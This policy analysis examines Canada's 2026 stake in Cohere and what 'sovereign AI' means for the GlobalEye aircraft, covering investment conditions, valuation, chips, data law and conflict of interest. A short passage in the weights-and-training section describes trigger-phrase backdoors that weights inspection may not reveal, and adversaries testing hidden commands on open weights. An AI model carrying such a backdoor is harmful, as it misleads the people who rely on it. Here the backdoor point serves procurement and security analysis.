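*Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists what Cohere promised in return. The company must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters. By 2030, it must create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It must also invest in Canadian research partnerships, create opportunities for students and recent graduates, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

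The government will receive regular reports on jobs and investment. Because it is paying in stages, it could presumably withhold a later payment if Cohere fell behind on its promises. It would lose that power after the last payment, unless the agreement includes other remedies.

As published, the conditions leave Cohere a good deal of freedom. They allow a second headquarters in Berlin and don't require Cohere to train its models in Canada or rent its computers from a Canadian company. Chips make up much of the cost of a modern AI data centre, so a large part of the C$1.7 billion could go to foreign suppliers.

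### The argument over the stake

Carney argued that as Cohere grows, more businesses and governments will be able to decide where their sensitive data is stored and who can see it. The government also expects to share in the profits if Cohere succeeds. François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, said that size matters in strategic industries and that other countries support their own AI companies. He called Cohere "a poster child" for state investment, as reported in BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026).

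In Soltys (2026), *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, AI minister Evan Solomon presents equity stakes as part of a wider effort to keep AI firms in Canada. The interview mentions Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies that Canada has lost. Solomon said it was his job to give such firms reasons to stay.

Many technology executives welcomed the deal, but policy specialists questioned whether the government should choose a winner and why it was investing so much in one company. According to BetaKit's *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026), the commitment is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a private technology company. It is triple the size of the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will buy stakes in small and medium-sized firms.

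Solomon replies that Cohere won't be the only one, and points to that fund. But if the government spends both sums in full, Cohere will receive three-quarters of the total. A better defence is that building large models takes far more money than building most software, so dividing the same amount among 20 companies might produce none that could compete. Even so, the new round is small compared with the roughly US$81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November.

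Venture capitalists raised a more practical complaint, asking which milestones Cohere must reach and what control the government gets. Jim Balsillie, who used to run the company that made the BlackBerry phone, argued that the deal weakens the case for strategic government investment.

The government calls the investment commercial and stresses that private investors are taking part. Their participation is some evidence that the price is reasonable, but several have other reasons to invest. Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere needs, and Bell is one of Cohere's customers.

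The price is high. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* estimates Cohere's annual recurring revenue at US$150 million in October 2025. Cohere says this revenue grew more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, which would bring it to about US$400 million. A valuation of US$20.5 billion is then about 51 times revenue. That is lower than the 68 times investors accepted in August 2025, but Cohere still has to grow quickly for years before taxpayers can expect a good return.

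### Who owns and runs Cohere

Cohere has more than 60 investors, according to figures Trinh cites from the research firm CB Insights. BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* names three American investors in the 2025 round: Nvidia and the investment arms of AMD and Salesforce. Another investor, Prosperity7, belongs to Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

Small shareholders can't normally read a customer's data or switch off its software. They matter more if someone offers to buy the company, but a Canadian stake of about 4.5% could not block a sale by itself. Some governments solve this by holding a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions whatever its size. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems. Canada hasn't announced such a right in Cohere, but it can review foreign takeovers under the Investment Canada Act and block those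 that threaten national security.

Hosting a company's headquarters gives a government more influence over it than owning a small stake does. Canadian courts have authority over a company incorporated in Canada, and ministers can easily meet the people who run it. That influence is weaker when senior managers and researchers work elsewhere. In March, Cohere listed headquarters in both Toronto and San Francisco, and Berlin would be a third.

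Cohere also depends on foreign customers. Sacra estimates that the American share of its revenue fell from about 85% to about 55% in less than a year, but that share was still exposed to a trade dispute with the United States.

### Weights and training

Canada has a strong position on weights (a model's parameters) because Cohere has published those of Command A+ for anyone to use. In July 2026 Cohere also signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting such open-weight models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026). The letter doesn't oblige Cohere to publish the weights of its future models.

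Open weights also weaken the case for a Canadian supplier. An air force could install an American, French or Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and have the same legal and physical control over it as over Cohere's. Anyone can also download Command A+, including an opponent who wants to test hidden commands on it before trying them on a GlobalEye.

The developer's nationality matters more for how the model was trained. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a certain phrase and then give wrong answers, and inspecting the weights won't reliably reveal this. Canada can question Cohere's staff, check their security clearances and ask for records of the training data, which it could hardly do with a Chinese company. But it would have to carry out these checks, because being based in Canada doesn't prove that Cohere trained the model soundly.

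Ownership of the weights also doesn't enable Canada to produce the next version, which requires researchers, data and a great deal of computing power. The federal conditions would bring more of all three to Canada, though Cohere already relies on the American company CoreWeave for a federally supported data centre there.

### Chips

Cohere is least independent in its hardware. BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere won’t get into the business of making chips* (2026) reports that Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said in September that the company does not want to make its own chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had all begun exploring or developing their own. Cohere works with both Nvidia and AMD, partly because customers want a choice of hardware. This protects customers against a shortage at one supplier but not against US government restrictions, since both suppliers are American.

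Designing a chip in Canada would help only a little. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and US export rules can apply to chips made abroad with certain American technology. Almost no country can make a modern AI chip alone, so by this standard hardly any AI is sovereign.

A ban on chip exports to Canada would threaten future models long before it stopped an existing one from running on the aircraft. Six GlobalEyes with two GPUs each would need twelve in total, and Canada could buy another twelve as spares. Developers who train large models, however, need thousands of chips and have to replace them every few years.

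### Hosting and the law

Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can obtain a legal order for data controlled by a provider under US jurisdiction, even if the provider stores it abroad. CoreWeave is clearly under US jurisdiction, and Cohere may be too because it has an office in San Francisco. When a customer uses Cohere's models through a cloud service, keeping the data in an Ontario data centre therefore doesn't guarantee that only Canadian courts can order its disclosure.

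Germany requires a licence to export software specially designed for military use. If engineers in Heidelberg wrote part of a GlobalEye tool, Canada might need German approval to receive it. The German government would almost certainly agree in normal times, because Canada is an ally, but it could take longer to approve a sale to the Emirates. Sweden has similar controls over what Saab exports.

### What on-premises use solves

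Running the software on Canadian military computers removes many of these problems. Cohere would hold no mission data that a foreign court could demand, and it could not cut off the service. This arrangement helps less with what the air force will need later. The table covers the case in which Canada has the model weights, a lasting licence and its own computers.

| Event | Effect on the installed system | What Canada would need |
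|---|---|---|
| Cohere fails or a foreign company buys it | It keeps running | Someone to maintain the software and supply better models |
| A foreign court demands data from Cohere | None, if Cohere holds no Canadian data | Proof that fault reports sent to Cohere contained nothing secret |
| The United States blocks chip exports | It runs until the hardware fails | Spare chips bought in advance |
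| Canada falls out with Saab or Sweden | The model runs, but its connection to the mission system may become outdated | The rights and skills to change that connection |
| Researchers find a security flaw | It runs with the flaw | A tested repair that staff can install without a network |

The dispute with Saab would be the hardest of these to prepare for. A large language model is fairly easy to replace because several companies publish capable ones, but only Saab knows the details of GlobalEye's mission system. If the contract doesn't let Canada change the software that connects the two, a Canadian model won't make the aircraft much more independent. Saab's promise to share intellectual property could therefore matter more than Cohere's nationality.

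"Sovereign AI" reasonably describes Cohere's product if it means that Canada can keep its data private and continue using the software without anyone's permission, but the term is misleading if it implies that Canada could build, repair and improve the whole system alone.

### Buyer and shareholder

Canada is negotiating with Saab over GlobalEye while investing in Cohere, which Saab has named as its partner for the aircraft. Industrial participation was still open to negotiation in September, according to Großwald's *Saab and Canada's Defence Investment Agency Sign a Non-Binding Term Sheet* (2026), so the talks could come to include work for Cohere.

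The stake can't explain why Canada chose Saab, because Carney announced the choice five months before the investment. But the government was already interested in Cohere in autumn 2025, when Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, promised to build it into "a Canadian champion". The government was in private talks with Saab at the time, so Saab had good reason to think that a deal with Cohere would please Joly.

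Canada's direct financial interest is small. If Saab paid Cohere C$20 million a year and Cohere kept a tenth of that as profit, Canada's 4.5% share of the profit would be C$90,000 a year. Canada could gain more from a rise in the value of its shares. If investors still valued Cohere at 51 times its revenue, the contract would add about C$1 billion to the company's value and C$46 million to Canada's stake, at least on paper. Even that is less than 1% of the C$5 billion Canada expects to spend on the aircraft, so it would be a poor reason to choose one aircraft over another.

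It could still influence smaller decisions. Officials may have to choose between Cohere's software and a rival's, decide how much credit Saab earns for hiring Cohere, or report that a trial has failed. In each case, one outcome would help a company that the prime minister has publicly backed. Saab might also include AI that the air force doesn't need and recover the cost in the price of the aircraft.

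Nobody appears to have publicly alleged a conflict of interest over Cohere and GlobalEye. The closest objection comes from Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group founded by technology entrepreneurs. Speaking of Ottawa's technology investments in general, she warned that it was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator of the same companies". When Soltys raised her concern with Solomon, he defended the stakes as a way to keep companies in Canada. That is a reason to invest, but it doesn't settle how officials should choose between Cohere and its competitors. Critics of the aircraft purchase, including those Esprit de Corps responds to, have focused on the air force's requirements.

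Governments often buy from companies they partly own. France owns about a quarter of Thales, and Italy owns about 30% of Leonardo, which makes GlobalEye's maritime radar. A stake can help the buyer, because a shareholder may get better information and has a reason to keep an important supplier in business. The stake becomes a problem when the same people are responsible for making the investment succeed and for judging the product.

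The government hasn't announced any safeguard specific to this case. The staged payments and reports protect its investment but don't ensure that a later purchase would be fair. Canada's Conflict of Interest Act deals with the private interests of ministers and officials, which don't include a stake owned by the state. The auditor general could examine the matter, but probably only after the main decisions had been made.

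It is unclear whether Canada would treat Saab the same way if it offered a GlobalEye with another company's AI, or with none. The government could make this easier to check by excluding the officials who manage the Cohere stake from the aircraft talks, having the air force test Cohere's software against alternatives, and publishing any industrial credit Saab receives for working with Cohere.
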